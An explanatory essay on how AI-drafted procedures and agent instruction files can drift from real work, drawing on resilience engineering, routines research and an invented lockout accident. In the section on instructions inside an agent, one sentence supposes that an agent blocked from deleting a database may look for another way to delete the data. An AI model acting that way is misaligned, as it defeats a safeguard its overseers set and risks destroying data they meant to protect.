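# Risks when AI systems write the procedures that govern human and machine work

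## What procedures are, who follows them, and how AI came to write them

A procedure is a written account of how to do a task. Examples include a surgical checklist, a chemical plant's start-up manual, a company's expenses policy and the instructions a programmer leaves for an AI system working on the same code. Organisations write procedures so that different people do a job the same way, newcomers can learn it, and inspectors have something to check against. Since language models, which are programs that generate text, came into wide use in the early 2020s, people have also used them to draft procedures. A model can write a safety procedure in a minute, in the confident style of a specialist, without anyone having looked at the place where it will be used. Safety researchers, students of organisations, regulators and software engineers disagree about how this affects the gap between written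 rules and actual work.

### Documents and the work they describe

The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide to writing procedures defines a standard operating procedure as written instructions that document a routine or repetitive activity in an organisation (EPA, 2001). One of its examples is a list of steps for sampling surface water. Policies and specifications also count as procedures when they direct work.

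Safety researchers distinguish the written procedure from both work-as-imagined, which is how those who plan, write or manage the work suppose it goes, and work-as-done, which is how people or machines carry it out under real conditions. *The realities of procedure deviance* (Mendoza, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study of a large chemical company, gives the example of a writer with little experience of a task who assumes that every step must come in a fixed order. One worker in the study described the written sequence for inspecting a car before loading, but actually finished everything low down before climbing to the top. *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) traces the distinction between work-as-imagined and work-as-done to French ergonomics of the 1950s.

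The gap is the difference between the written procedure and work-as-done. *More Views from Elsewhere* (2017), a collection of short accounts by health workers in the air traffic safety magazine HindSight, includes an example from a pharmacist. Guidelines require staff to prepare an injection immediately before giving it, but on a short-staffed ward they may prepare doses in advance. A gap is not necessarily a fault, since the worker with the car may well have found the better order. The written procedure can also differ from what managers believe, as when a supervisor knows that a rule is obsolete but leaves it in the manual.

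In a study by Mendoza and colleagues, workers reported deviating from written procedures more often than administrators estimated. The 26 workers, all at one plant, said they deviated 31 percent of the time on average. The 13 administrators, spread over several sites, guessed 20 percent on average, and the three of them who relied on internal error reports put it at 5 percent. Answers in both groups ranged from 0 to 90 percent, so the averages are rough. Still, the error reports seem to have included only a small part of the deviations that workers admitted to an interviewer.

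A detached document is a procedure whose author, human or AI, neither observed nor tried the work. In HindSight, the surgeon Craig McIlhenny describes a safety policy for operating-theatre lasers that a supervisor from a distant site writes with "no knowledge of local practice". Staff work around the policy where it is impractical, but when the supervisor visits, they say that everyone follows it to the letter. After an accident, the staff are judged against it. This is one surgeon's account of a policy written by a person, and it doesn't show how common such policies are.

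According to Hollnagel (2014), people who plan their own work quickly notice when the plan and the work don't match, and they correct one or the other. Plans for other people are usually written elsewhere and earlier, by authors who lack up-to-date knowledge of the workplace and get little feedback. *What does Work-As-Imagined (WAI) And Work-As-Done (WAD) Mean?* lists what such an author tends to take for granted: inputs are regular, resources match demands, conditions stay within normal limits and other people behave as prescribed.

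### Language models, agents and their instruction files

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text until it can predict, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. They then train it further to use this ability to answer requests, called prompts. Without outside tools, the model's answer draws only on the prompt and the patterns it absorbed in training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies such models as general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Because of that breadth, the same model that drafts a wedding speech can also draft crane procedures or laboratory protocols, and nobody needs a special program for them.

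An agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps to complete a task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act and directly affect their environment. An agent works in a loop. A surrounding program, called the harness, passes the task to the model, which produces an action, such as a command to open a file or run a test. The harness executes the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next action. A coding agent may repeat this loop dozens of times to fix one bug.

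Agents also read procedures. A coding agent, for example, may read a context file, which holds standing instructions, before it works on a project. The website of one shared format, AGENTS.md, describes it as a README for agents, after the introductory file that programmers write for one another. The site's sample entries include commands for installing the project's components and running its tests, and a rule about quotation marks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) draws tasks from 12 software projects whose developers had written such files. The files averaged 641 words and ranged from 24 to about 2,000. Part of a typical context file only describes the project, and the rest directs work as a list of steps does.

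A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for one kind of task. Its main file includes a short description so the agent can find the skill when a task calls for it. A skill for a scientific data format might explain the format's oddities and include a small program that reads it. Skills resemble works manuals. According to *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures whether skills help, they encode standard operating procedures along with a field's conventions and rules of thumb.

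### How an AI-drafted procedure comes about

The EPA guide recommends that the people who do the work write the procedure, so knowledge of the site comes in at the beginning. If the process has many parts, they should write it as a team. Someone with experience then reviews the draft, ideally someone other than the writer tests it, and the supervisor and a quality officer sign it. The later edition, EPA (2007), suggests reviewing the procedure again every one or two years.

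With a language model the sequence usually runs as follows, and the site can enter at each point or at none.

1. Somebody writes a prompt. It may be a single line asking for a procedure for entering storage tanks, or it may include the old procedure, the equipment list, recent incident reports and notes from conversations with the crew. Knowledge of the site enters here only as text, and only if the person has it to give.
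2. The model produces a draft. Unless someone has connected it to the site's records, nothing new about the site comes in, and where the prompt leaves a hole the model tends to fill it with what is usual elsewhere.
3. A person edits the draft. A worker who does the job can strike out a step that the actual ladder or valve makes impossible. An editor from head office can mostly improve the wording.
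4. A manager approves it. The signature adds knowledge of the site if the manager has some, or sends the draft to somebody who does.
5. The organisation releases it. From then on, knowledge can flow back through complaints, accidents, trial runs and scheduled reviews.

An AI-drafted procedure will be detached from the work if the prompt is one line long and the people who edit and approve the draft have never entered a tank, even if every stage was completed. It need not be if the prompt is full of the crew's own notes and the crew edits the draft. The main change from the EPA's scheme, in which the worker writes the procedure, is that the worker now supplies material for the prompt or reviews the finished text, and can easily be left out of both.

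Site procedures also have the least need for the content that a model supplies on its own. The EPA guide warns that citing a published method is not always acceptable, because the method may lack information that staff need to carry it out in-house. It quotes a water analysis standard that attributes much of the variation between laboratories citing the same general reference to small differences in how each performs the test. A local procedure is meant to specify those details. Developers train models on text such as published methods, but mostly not on one laboratory's unwritten adjustments to them.

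Organisations have reasons to take the quick route anyway. Carl Horsley, an intensive-care doctor, reports in HindSight that his organisation had 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines. Of these, 28 percent were out of date, and nearly 19 percent had been opened fewer than five times, even counting visits by their authors. Many existed to satisfy external agencies. When an organisation only needs to have a document, a fluent draft that costs almost nothing is enough.

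Unlike most workplaces, a software project consists largely of text that an agent can read. Several coding agents have a command, often "/init", that makes the agent look through a project and write its context file. Gloaguen and colleagues note that agent developers recommend this practice. An agent that ran the build commands before writing them down has tried that part of the work. One that only read the folders has seen the workplace without attempting a task in it, so its file is still detached in the sense above.

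### Two kinds of reader

A worker can check a procedure against the job while following it. If a step calls for a valve that the plant removed last year, the worker can see that the valve is gone and will ask a colleague, find another way or stop. Users told Mendoza and colleagues that they have to depart from the text when it contains errors. Twelve of the 26 users said they deviated more on frequent tasks because they knew them well, and 14 said they deviated less on infrequent tasks because they didn't know them well. Someone who does a job once a year relies most on the document and is least able to see where it is wrong.

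The harness places the context file in the model's input together with the request and the results of earlier steps, and the model generates its next action from all of this text. According to the AGENTS.md site, the agent "simply parses the text you provide". If the file lists test commands, the agent will attempt to run them and fix any failures before it finishes.

Agents, like people, sometimes depart from a written procedure. When a command fails, the error message becomes part of the agent's next input, and a capable agent will often try something else. An instruction from the user in the chat also overrides the file. A step that is wrong for the project is harder to catch when it runs without an error, such as a command for an old set of tests that still pass. The agent's input may then contain no sign of the mistake, whereas a colleague who attended last month's meeting might remember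 that the team had abandoned those tests.

Workers also remember what they learnt on earlier shifts, so a crew can keep a plant running for years by working around a bad step while the document stays wrong. An agent generally starts each task from the same file, so unless its harness keeps notes from earlier sessions, it receives the same bad line every time until someone changes it.

### How many such files exist

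Instruction files for AI agents have multiplied quickly. OpenAI dates the release of the AGENTS.md format to August 2025. In February 2026, Gloaguen and colleagues reported that over 60,000 public code repositories contained an instruction file. They took that figure from the format's website, which still showed it in June, so it comes from a single count and is probably now too low. A single project can contain many of these files, and the AGENTS.md website mentions 88 in OpenAI's main repository.

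Skills are far more numerous. Li and colleagues counted 2,014,000 in a snapshot from spring 2026, compared with about 37,000 in January of that year. About 1.77 million came from online marketplaces, 235,000 from GitHub and other direct sources, and the rest from partners. The team removed duplicates within each source but not between them, so a skill on both GitHub and a marketplace may be counted twice. Skills also cover work outside programming, with business workflows and operations making up 17 percent of the category labels.

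Both figures measure how much written instruction agents now have available, whether people or models wrote it, so they give only an upper limit on the AI-written part. Even an upper limit is hard to establish for human workplaces, because hospitals and refineries seldom put their policies and manuals in public repositories where researchers could count them.

Resilience engineers, who study how work succeeds under changing conditions, hold that workers routinely supply what documents leave out, and they would expect drafting detached from the work to add to that burden. Researchers on organisational routines doubt that a document produces a way of working at all, because they distinguish people's general idea of a routine from its particular performances, and a text is neither. Advocates of AI drafting answer that a model can take in records and workers' accounts that no human author had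 time for, and can revise a procedure as soon as the work changes. Many regulators and professional bodies rely on a named person to review the draft and answer for it, while some engineers want procedures precise enough for machines to follow exactly. These groups disagree on questions that evidence can address. One is whether reviewers notice what a fluent draft omits. Another is whether agents do better with instructions that an AI wrote, given that Li and colleagues found gains from expert-curated skills and Gloaguen and colleagues found no reliable gain from context files. The others are whether revising a bad procedure from records of the work repairs it, and what happens to errors when one AI writes the rules for others.

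## Resilience engineering on why workers supply what documents leave out

Resilience engineers argue that for most kinds of work nobody can write a complete procedure, because working conditions don't always match what the writer assumed. According to Hollnagel, makers of computer chips and medicines can keep conditions close to those assumptions, at considerable cost. Most other industries can't, so on some days part of the procedure will be wrong or missing, and the person doing the job has to correct or complete it.

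Adding detail to a procedure does not remove the gaps that workers have to fill. In *Safety regulation*, Hale, Borys and Adams distinguish rules that set a goal, such as driving safely, from rules that tell people how to arrive at a safe method and rules that specify the action itself. They argue that the more closely rules specify actions, the more exceptions there will be. Even a rule that everyone on a construction site must wear an approved hard hat leaves the reader to work out who approves the hat and whether the site includes its offices. Rule-makers then extend the rules to cover the exceptions, usually after an accident they had not foreseen.

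Dekker's *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003) gives the example of the checklist that airline pilots complete before landing. Most of its items are mechanical, such as lowering the landing gear, and an engineer could program a computer to do them. Yet no airliner had a fully automated version when Dekker wrote, because approaches differ in timing, workload and priorities. The list helps pilots structure the job, but they have to judge when to do each item.

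Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, call workers' adaptability the putty that fills the cracks between work-as-imagined and work-as-done. They retell a study of operating theatres that had acquired new equipment for monitoring heart patients. Before each operation, the staff went through a long set-up they had devised themselves, plugging in cables, assigning labels and fixing the display, so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although the machine never produced it on its own. Hollnagel and Dekker find it ironic that managers introduce procedures to make human work less variable, when procedures only function because human work varies.

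In the traditional approach to safety management, which Hollnagel calls Safety-I, managers investigate why things went wrong and try to re-establish the work as planned. He proposes Safety-II, in which they study the ordinary adjustments that usually make things go right. In the white paper *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2015), Hollnagel, Robert Wears and Jeffrey Braithwaite recommend combining the two, because the older approach can still deal with many adverse events.

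Rules also have a strong safety record. In *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety*, Le Coze and Journé describe a French train that caught fire at Meudon in 1842 after the controller had locked the carriage doors. Fifty-five passengers died, and the rule on locking doors changed. The design rule for lifeboats also changed after the Titanic, which carried 20, half of what it needed. Even a skilled crew on a later ship could not have made up for missing lifeboats by improvising. Most resilience engineers would accept this, but they dispute the further belief that safety follows from obeying the written rules.

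### Two ways to have an accident

*Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews research since 1986 and describes two models of rules. In the top-down model, experts devise comprehensive rules and impose them on workers, and managers treat violations as bad behaviour to suppress. In the bottom-up model, workers are the experts, rules are local and changing, and much of a worker's competence lies in fitting them to the situation. Dekker drew a similar contrast ten years earlier and argued for the second model.

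Dekker objects that studies linking accidents to deviations from procedure look only at flights that crashed. One such study, for an aircraft manufacturer, named pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. If crews deviate about as often on flights that land safely, as he says other research suggests, finding deviations before a crash explains little. He also points to labour disputes in which staff slow an organisation down by obeying every rule. The Mercatus Center, a research institute that campaigns against heavy regulation, repeats a finding that about 95 percent of Dutch railway workers said they could not do their jobs if they followed all the rules.

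However, Mendoza and colleagues cite an international survey of operators in which more deviation from procedures was associated with more incidents and near misses. Bad procedures might cause both, so the correlation does not show that deviation is dangerous in itself, but it does make deviation harder to dismiss as harmless.

Dekker's best example of the gap between procedures and practice in ordinary work is aircraft maintenance. Mechanics may lack the right part or have only half an hour to turn round an aircraft with several faults. They improvise, teach one another how, and keep unofficial notes. When a mechanic signs off a job, the supervisor assumes the mechanic followed the procedures, but the mechanic means that the job got done despite the shortages. As long as the aircraft fly safely, the supervisor has no reason to ask how the mechanic did the work.

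Adaptation still carries risks. Dekker describes a double bind, in which workers can cause harm by sticking to a procedure that no longer fits or by departing from it without knowing enough. His main case is the airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998. After the crew reported smoke, the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and suggested dumping fuel early so the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire, and put off the decision on fuel. The fire spread, the aircraft became uncontrollable and all 229 people aboard died. Dekker relies on a newspaper account from the following January, and he doesn't claim that the co-pilot's plan would have saved them. Neither pilot could tell how bad the fire was or how much time they had. If they had rushed the landing and crashed, people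 would have blamed them for ignoring the checklist.

Stricter enforcement makes workers wait for more evidence before they depart from a procedure, which uses up time in an emergency. Giving workers more freedom without more skill makes them more likely to adapt procedures badly. Adaptation can also go wrong slowly, as each small departure that causes no harm becomes normal and the next one starts from there. Dekker therefore wants organisations to monitor the gap between procedures and practice, find out why it exists and train people to judge when to adapt.

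In the second part of their review, *Working to rule or working safely?* (2013), Hale and Borys try to keep what is good in both models. They propose a scheme, to be tested in the field, in which workers help make the rules and then keep them up to date through regular discussion with supervisors, who bring in technical and legal experts. They are less patient with the gap between rules and practice than Hollnagel, who values it as a source of information and doesn't expect it to close. Lofquist, Dyson and Trønnes, who studied a Norwegian oil and gas organisation, quote Hale and Borys telling researchers to "stop bitching about the gap" and start closing it.

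### What researchers found at a chemical company

Researchers at Texas A&M University have tried to observe the gap between written procedures and actual work in the petrochemical industry. Mendoza and colleagues interviewed 26 workers and 13 administrators while a chemical company was moving its procedures from paper to tablets. The two groups differed on how often workers deviated from procedures and why. Five administrators said that workers deviated by mistake. No workers said this, and 12 described deviating on purpose. Seven workers said that colleagues, trainers or direct supervisors influenced how closely they followed a procedure, which no administrator mentioned.

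| Reason for deviating | Administrators (of 13) | Workers (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, layout and other surroundings | 8 | 4 |
| The organisation | 3 | 5 |
| The work group | 0 | 7 |
| The task | 5 | 18 |
| The individual | 12 | 20 |

The row for the task needs careful reading, because the interviewers asked only the workers whether they deviated differently on frequent and infrequent tasks. People also tend to overstate how well they follow guidelines, and they can't report mistakes they never noticed. So the interviews can't establish how often workers deviated by accident.

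Administrators and workers also wanted somewhat different documents. A much larger share of administrators asked for detail, although the numbers were similar (eight administrators and nine workers). One worker complained of procedures that turned a little step into an entire page, and another wanted something closer to a checklist for experienced loaders. Mendoza and colleagues recommend that the people with the most experience of a task help edit its procedure.

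*Performance Analysis Technique*, by Ashraf, Jei and colleagues, presents a method for judging whether a particular deviation was wise, which interviews cannot show. The method compares a written procedure with a recording of the work. The paper's example is a 16-step task on an offshore oil platform, in which a worker flushes a column attached to a tank so that the tank's level gauge reads correctly. Hard-hat cameras recorded workers doing the task in a realistic training simulator. Four researchers separately coded each step by whether the worker skipped it, did it in the written order and did it as described, then discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

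In the coding, the researchers found three deviations. The worker closed two valves in the reverse order, opened a vent quickly where the procedure said slowly, and apparently never disposed of the drained fluid. The column was flushed without incident, so the researchers could not tell from the result alone which deviations were harmless and which were dangerous. They instead drew a diagram linking each step to its purpose, up to the safe running of the whole system. Closing the valves in either order isolates the column, so they judged the swap acceptable and suggested that the company might allow it in the procedure. The vent releases gas under pressure, and opening it quickly could injure the worker or damage a valve, so they recommended training, clearer instructions or equipment that prevents it.

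This demonstration covers one task in a simulator, and others still need to validate the method elsewhere, according to the paper. But it gives resilience engineering a way to sort deviations by their consequences, which the field often lacks. It also shows how much can depend on one word in a procedure, even though a draft without "slowly" would still have 16 steps in a sensible order.

### Safety clutter

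Procedures can also fail by accumulating. Safety researchers use the term safety clutter for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make work safer. The term relies on a distinction that Rae and Provan (2019) make in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. Safety work is what an organisation does to manage safety, such as writing policies and filling in forms, and the safety of work is the prevention of injury. Safety work may help prevent injury, but Rae and Provan argue that it is primarily a performance and that preventing injury is only part of its purpose.

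In *Safety clutter* (June 2026), Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues describe three ways in which clutter grows. Organisations duplicate activities that serve the same function. They apply rules outside the settings that needed them, such as by making office staff follow a protocol for high-risk field work. They also specify simple precautions in so much detail that the precautions become a burden. Requirements are easier to add than to remove, because an accident or outside audit often prompts a new one, while few occasions prompt anyone to look for old ones to delete.

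*Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people from Australian construction firms, clients, unions and regulators. A union representative described 32-page method statements, which set out how a crew will do hazardous work safely. An employers' representative said that nobody read the ones of 60 to 90 pages, so firms had added a short risk assessment card covering the same hazards but kept the long document. One firm could track its vehicles in real time but still made drivers fill in the old journey form.

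Raheemy and colleagues held three day-long discussions with 29 construction safety professionals, and one researcher then spent about 200 hours with crews on 11 sites. They conclude that whether a safety activity is clutter depends on how people carry it out, so the same briefing can be useful on one site and a waste of time on another. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), a summary for safety professionals, quotes a participant who spent more than 90 minutes each morning on overlapping forms. A safety coordinator described a generic, outdated policy that "does not match what we actually do now".

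The researchers were looking for examples of clutter, so they could sort it into types but not estimate how much of a typical safety system it makes up. No one has yet shown that clutter causes serious injuries. Raheemy and colleagues argue more modestly that it takes up time and attention that supervisors could spend on controlling dangerous work. Lim and colleagues add that no one has tested the effects of removing supposed clutter, and that some of it may protect people in ways its critics have missed.

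### What AI drafting could change

The documents in these studies were written by people, or were presumably thought to be, so the studies can't show what happens when a language model drafts them. But the theory suggests four effects. Each could occur without the others, so it makes sense to test them separately.

One risk is that AI-written drafts will fit the work less well because the model has not seen it. Researchers could collect procedures for the same tasks from models and from experienced workers, film crews as they use each set, and code the results as Ashraf and colleagues did. Counting all deviations equally would mislead, because swapping two valves would count the same as opening a vent too fast, and a newcomer who carried out a wrong step as written would not count at all. A fair test would count the departures that the site forces on workers and the hazards missing from the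 text. It would also vary how much information about the site the prompt contains.

When AI drafts procedures, managers may also no longer have to talk to workers. A safety manager who doesn't know how to isolate a machine has to ask a fitter or leave the step blank, but a model can fill it in without anyone asking. Hale and colleagues describe rule management as a cycle of nine steps. The sixth is deciding what needs a rule, based on an analysis of how people actually work, the seventh is writing the rule, and the eighth is testing and approving it. Hale and colleagues want workers involved in all three. A quick draft saves time on the seventh step and makes it easier to skip the sixth. An organisation could check whether this happens by recording, for each new procedure, whom the writer consulted and how long the writer spent at the workplace. AI might increase contact with workers if managers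 used the hours they saved to visit the shop floor.

The number of documents is easier to measure. If the labour of writing has limited paperwork, drafting with AI should produce more and longer procedures, while removing old ones stays as hard as before. Organisations that keep their policies online can count them before and after adopting AI, and can check how often staff open each one. An increase alone would not prove clutter, since some of the new procedures might cover dangerous tasks that had none. The number could also fall, because a model could help find duplicates.

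The last effect is that an approver may miss what an AI draft leaves out. In an unfinished draft, a blank, a question mark or a clumsy sentence often shows where the author was unsure. A model writes as smoothly about the parts it has guessed as about the parts it has right, so its draft may lack these signs. To test this, researchers could remove any mention of the same hazard from a rough draft and a polished one, then compare how many reviewers notice. If reviewers notice equally often, polish does not explain why they miss omissions, even if AI drafts omit more.

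### An invented accident with a jamming machine

In July 2026, Rick Tobin used a fictional accident to illustrate several of these worries in an EHS Today article, *When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake?*. Tobin is the president of Bongarde Media, which sells safety training and compliance material and is a partner of the magazine's education platform, so he has a commercial interest in persuading employers that a free chatbot draft is not enough.

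An old machine at a factory jams regularly. For years workers have cleared it by opening a guard, reaching in and pulling the material free. After a near miss, the safety manager asks an AI system for a compliant lockout procedure for clearing jams on industrial machinery. Lockout means cutting off a machine's energy sources and locking the controls so nobody can restart it while someone is inside. The draft covers shutdown, isolation, applying the lock, checking and restarting, and comes with a short quiz. The manager tidies the format, adds the company's logo and assigns it as an online course. Two months later the machine seriously injures a worker.

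Investigators then find that the procedure left out stored pneumatic pressure. Compressed air can remain in a machine's lines and cylinders after the power is off and the supply is closed, and it can still move a part. Without departing from the procedure, a worker could lock the electrical switch, press the start button to confirm that nothing happens, and reach in while a cylinder was still under pressure. In Dekker's terms this is a failure to adapt, but the worker had no cue that the procedure needed adapting.

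The prompt named neither the machine nor its manufacturer, so the model could not know which energy sources this machine had. A good general draft would have listed stored air among the hazards to check for, but the model could not have said where on this machine to release the air. The manager edited the draft for appearance. Maintenance staff, who were most likely to know about the air lines, never saw the draft, and nobody tried it at the machine. Workers passed the quiz, which tested whether they knew the document.

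The story fits three of the four predictions. The author had not seen the work, the draft replaced a conversation with maintenance, and its professional look seems to have reassured the manager. The story doesn't test the prediction about the number of documents, because the factory apparently gained only one procedure where it had relied on habit. The lack of an earlier procedure also complicates the comparison, because workers had been reaching into the machine with no lockout, and even a flawed procedure that cut the electricity would have removed one danger. The new risk is that workers who had been wary of the machine might trust it once they had locked the switch. Tobin doesn't say whether his workers did, and an invented case could not settle the question.

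Tobin thinks the worst AI-written safety content will be 80 percent right but missing the 20 percent that matters most. The percentages are illustrative, but the worry is reasonable, because an obviously wrong procedure would probably prompt someone to call maintenance. He still recommends that employers use AI for first drafts and have competent people check them against the actual job.

### Human experts write detached documents too

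The omission in Tobin's story could have happened without an AI. If the manager had copied a lockout procedure from a trade association, or hired a consultant who never visited, the procedure would still have left out the air pressure. A contractor told Lim and colleagues that company safety managers prepare safety documents without consulting workers or trying to capture what they know. Workers in the study by Mendoza and colleagues blamed some of their deviations on the disconnect between the people who write procedures and the people who do the task. Resilience engineers had been making this complaint for decades before chatbots could write policies.

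The resilience engineering argument can accommodate the objection because it treats the writer's detachment from the work as the problem, whether the writer is a person or an AI. A model that works from the crew's own account of the machine, with a fitter correcting the draft at the machine's guard, may well produce a better procedure than an expert at head office. By the same reasoning, human authorship doesn't guarantee a good procedure, and a company that banned AI drafting but kept its consultants' templates would have gained little.

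Given this objection, a critic of AI drafting has to show that organisations using AI release documents detached from the work more often than they did before, or release so many more of them that workers can't keep up. Finding AI-written procedures that miss a hazard is not enough. Comparing AI drafts with an ideal procedure, written by the crew and tested at the machine, would make past practice look better than it was, because many workplaces never had such a procedure.

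## Routines research on why a document does not produce a way of working

Even a procedure that a crew wrote and tested at the machine becomes a way of working only when the crew does the job, shift after shift, in a manner that its members recognise as the same job. Researchers on organisational routines study how people manage this. They define a routine as a recognisable, repetitive pattern of interdependent actions by several participants, such as hiring staff, setting prices or handing over patients between shifts. In much of their work since 2000, they warn against confusing a routine with the document that describes it.

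### A routine as an idea and as performances

Many earlier theorists treated routines as a source of inertia. Feldman (2000), in *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*, argued that routines have great potential for change because participants respond to the results of earlier rounds. Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, sought to explain how the same routine can both persist and change. They adapted a distinction from the sociologist Bruno Latour and divided a routine into two aspects. The ostensive aspect is participants' general idea of the routine, roughly what hospital staff mean by "the handover". The performative aspect is what particular people do at a particular time and place, such as the handover on one ward last Tuesday night.

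Each aspect shapes the other. The general idea guides people through a performance and helps them explain it to a newcomer. Performances in turn create, maintain and sometimes modify the idea. Suppose that after a near miss one nurse starts every handover with the patient's allergies. If colleagues copy this, within a few months "the handover" on that ward begins with allergies, although nobody decided on the change and the written form still has them on the second page.

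Keeping a routine stable also takes work. *Beyond Routines as Things* (Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, 2016) describes routines as effortful accomplishments, because people often have to vary what they do to produce the same pattern. Resilience engineers say much the same about workers' adaptations, but routines researchers add that a variation can mean something to the other participants. In one study the paper cites, of handovers between intensive care doctors, a doctor who gave information out of the usual order could be signalling that the patient needed a longer discussion. A written template could record the usual order, but if the hospital made doctors complete it strictly from top to bottom, they would lose that signal.

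Researchers have not agreed on what the ostensive aspect is. In early accounts it was close to an abstract understanding of the routine. Feldman later moved towards describing it as a pattern that people create by acting, and Feldman and colleagues write that participants may or may not articulate this pattern. That complicates the advice to put the crew's own account into the prompt, because asking people how they do a job may recover only the part they can describe.

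### Where the document stands

In this theory a written procedure is an artifact that lies outside both aspects, so it can differ from one or both of them. A crew may agree with the manual that they should isolate a pump before opening it, and still skip that step on a bad night. Or the manual may be ten years old, and the crew's idea of the job and their performance of it match each other while only the text is wrong. An auditor who compared only the text with the work would find a gap in both cases, but rewriting the manual would help only in the second.

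The ostensive aspect also differs from work-as-imagined because everyone who takes part in a routine, including the workers, has some idea of it, and a fitter's idea may not match a supervisor's.

In *Designing routines*, Pentland and Feldman (2008) use a failed software implementation to show the harm in what their subtitle calls the folly of designing artifacts while hoping for patterns of action. They object to the assumptions behind such projects. Designers who concentrate on the artifact come to think of the routine as a thing too, something an organisation can build and install. They also assume a strong form of technological determinism, the belief that people's behaviour will follow from the technology they are given. But participants generate a routine each time they perform it, and a designer who has finished the software has not yet dealt with how they will do so. For example,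 a purchasing system may have a tidy approval screen while the staff have never agreed who can approve an urgent order when the manager is on leave.

As an alternative, Pentland and Feldman recommend designing with narrative networks, which they had introduced a year earlier in *Narrative Networks* (2007). The designer draws each action as a point and connects it to the actions that may come next. According to Michigan State University's *Networks of Action*, such a diagram covers the sequences people follow and those that could occur. For the purchasing system, one path would run from request to approval to order, and another from request to a phone call to the supplier to the order, with the approval added on Monday. A list of steps normally shows only the official path. A designer can use the diagram to ask which paths a new tool would close and what people would do then.

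One failed project can show that an artifact was not enough, but not how often artifacts fail. A researcher who starts from a failure is also likely to conclude that artifacts are weak.

### Why some artifacts bind

In *Artifacts at the centre of routines*, D'Adderio (2011) accepts that procedures are not routines. She calls procedures partial and selective representations, and agrees that managers can't get a performance merely by designing a procedure. But she complains that many scholars, after showing that documents don't determine action, treated documents as if they hardly mattered.

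The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that no rule can determine how it should be applied, since people can interpret almost any action as following it. Some sociologists concluded that a rule is whatever people make of it in practice. D'Adderio replies that technology often settles how a rule is applied in practice, because a technical system makes some actions easy and others impossible, and people tend to do whatever is easiest.

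D'Adderio's main example is software. Staff can in theory bypass the controls in a company's information system, but she finds that they seldom do, for several reasons. The system's categories become part of "the way we do things around here", so few people question them. Other departments rely on the data, so colleagues may not take into account work that an engineer does outside the system. The system makes departures easier for managers to see. And changing the controls takes time and programming skill that the people who dislike them usually don't have. She calls the resulting pressure to leave things as they are the "power of default".

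Her 2008 study of a vehicle manufacturer, which she retells in the later article, shows both this pressure and its limits. The company had built into its software a procedure for the engineering freeze, the deadline for design changes. The software arranged the product as design engineers saw it, as a tree of assemblies and their parts. Production engineers classified the same product by logical statements and found that the two schemes clashed. The programme managers, the IT department and manufacturing used the software to enforce the deadline and partly succeeded, but the design side still made substantial late changes. The company ended up with a compromise that contained pieces of the process each department wanted.

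D'Adderio places outcomes like this on a scale. At one end, a procedure merely describes the work and people ignore it. At the other, it prescribes the work completely, as when a computer repeats a sequence of instructions without anyone adapting it. She thinks both extremes are rare in organisations. Usually the procedure brings the work closer to what it describes, but some of the work still departs from it, and people revise the procedure or try again to enforce it.

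The dispute with Pentland and Feldman is therefore narrower than her call for a "small Copernican revolution" suggests. They put the artifact outside the routine, while she puts it at the centre. If a new procedure failed, they would look first at what people did and how one action led to the next. She would also ask who had shaped the procedure, whose view of the work it contained and which other systems depended on it. By 2016 the three had written an article with Nathalie Lazaric that counts objects as well as people among the participants in a routine. The article cites a study in which company-wide controls produced a wide range of unanticipated local adaptations, which gives some support to both positions.

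Much of the remaining difference between them seems to depend on how much trouble a person faces for departing from the document. An engineer can ignore a binder on a shelf without consequence until there is an audit or an accident, but ignoring a system that passes work to the next department may take up the whole afternoon. D'Adderio's cases come from high-technology manufacturers whose departments shared computer systems, where departures cause unusual trouble, so her findings probably apply less well to a policy that staff open twice a year.

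### Instructions inside an agent

A context file is more like D'Adderio's software than the binder, because an agent can't leave it unread the way a worker can leave a manual unread. The agent may still not follow the text faithfully.

The file also carries a local way of working from one task to the next, as the ostensive aspect does in a human crew. A crew's idea of how to do a task comes from many earlier performances and changes with them, whereas an agent usually starts without such a history. It has general habits from training and can infer some local ones from the project's code, but for the rest it depends mainly on the file.

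Not all of D'Adderio's reasons apply to context files. Altering a company's information system may take a programmer several weeks, but anyone with access to a context file can change a line in a minute, so in this respect the power of default should be weaker. However, somebody first has to notice that the line is bad. D'Adderio, following Latour, writes that the assumptions in a technology become visible when people start to question them. Operators will complain about a pointless check they have to do every morning, whereas an agent that runs one only adds slightly to a log that perhaps nobody reads.

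Engineers can also put a rule into the harness, for example by blocking the command that deletes a database. The agent may still look for another way to delete the data, but it can't reinterpret the block as it might reinterpret a written instruction. Such a rule lies near the prescriptive end of D'Adderio's scale, so an error in it would be harder to work around than the same error in a context file.

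### What an instant draft may skip

Writing a procedure is itself a routine, and part of that routine is deciding what the work is. D'Adderio draws here on an older idea in organisation theory, that standard procedures record how people resolved a local conflict of interests. Economists who study routines call such a resolution a truce.

Suppose a chemical plant needs a procedure for opening a pump. The operators think the shift supervisor should confirm that the pump is isolated, but the fitters want to check it themselves because their hands will be inside. The procedure has to name who does the check, so the two groups have to argue about it. By the end, they may have changed their minds about the job as well as the text. In Feldman and Pentland's terms, the discussion would then have changed the ostensive aspect of the routine before anyone had followed the new procedure.

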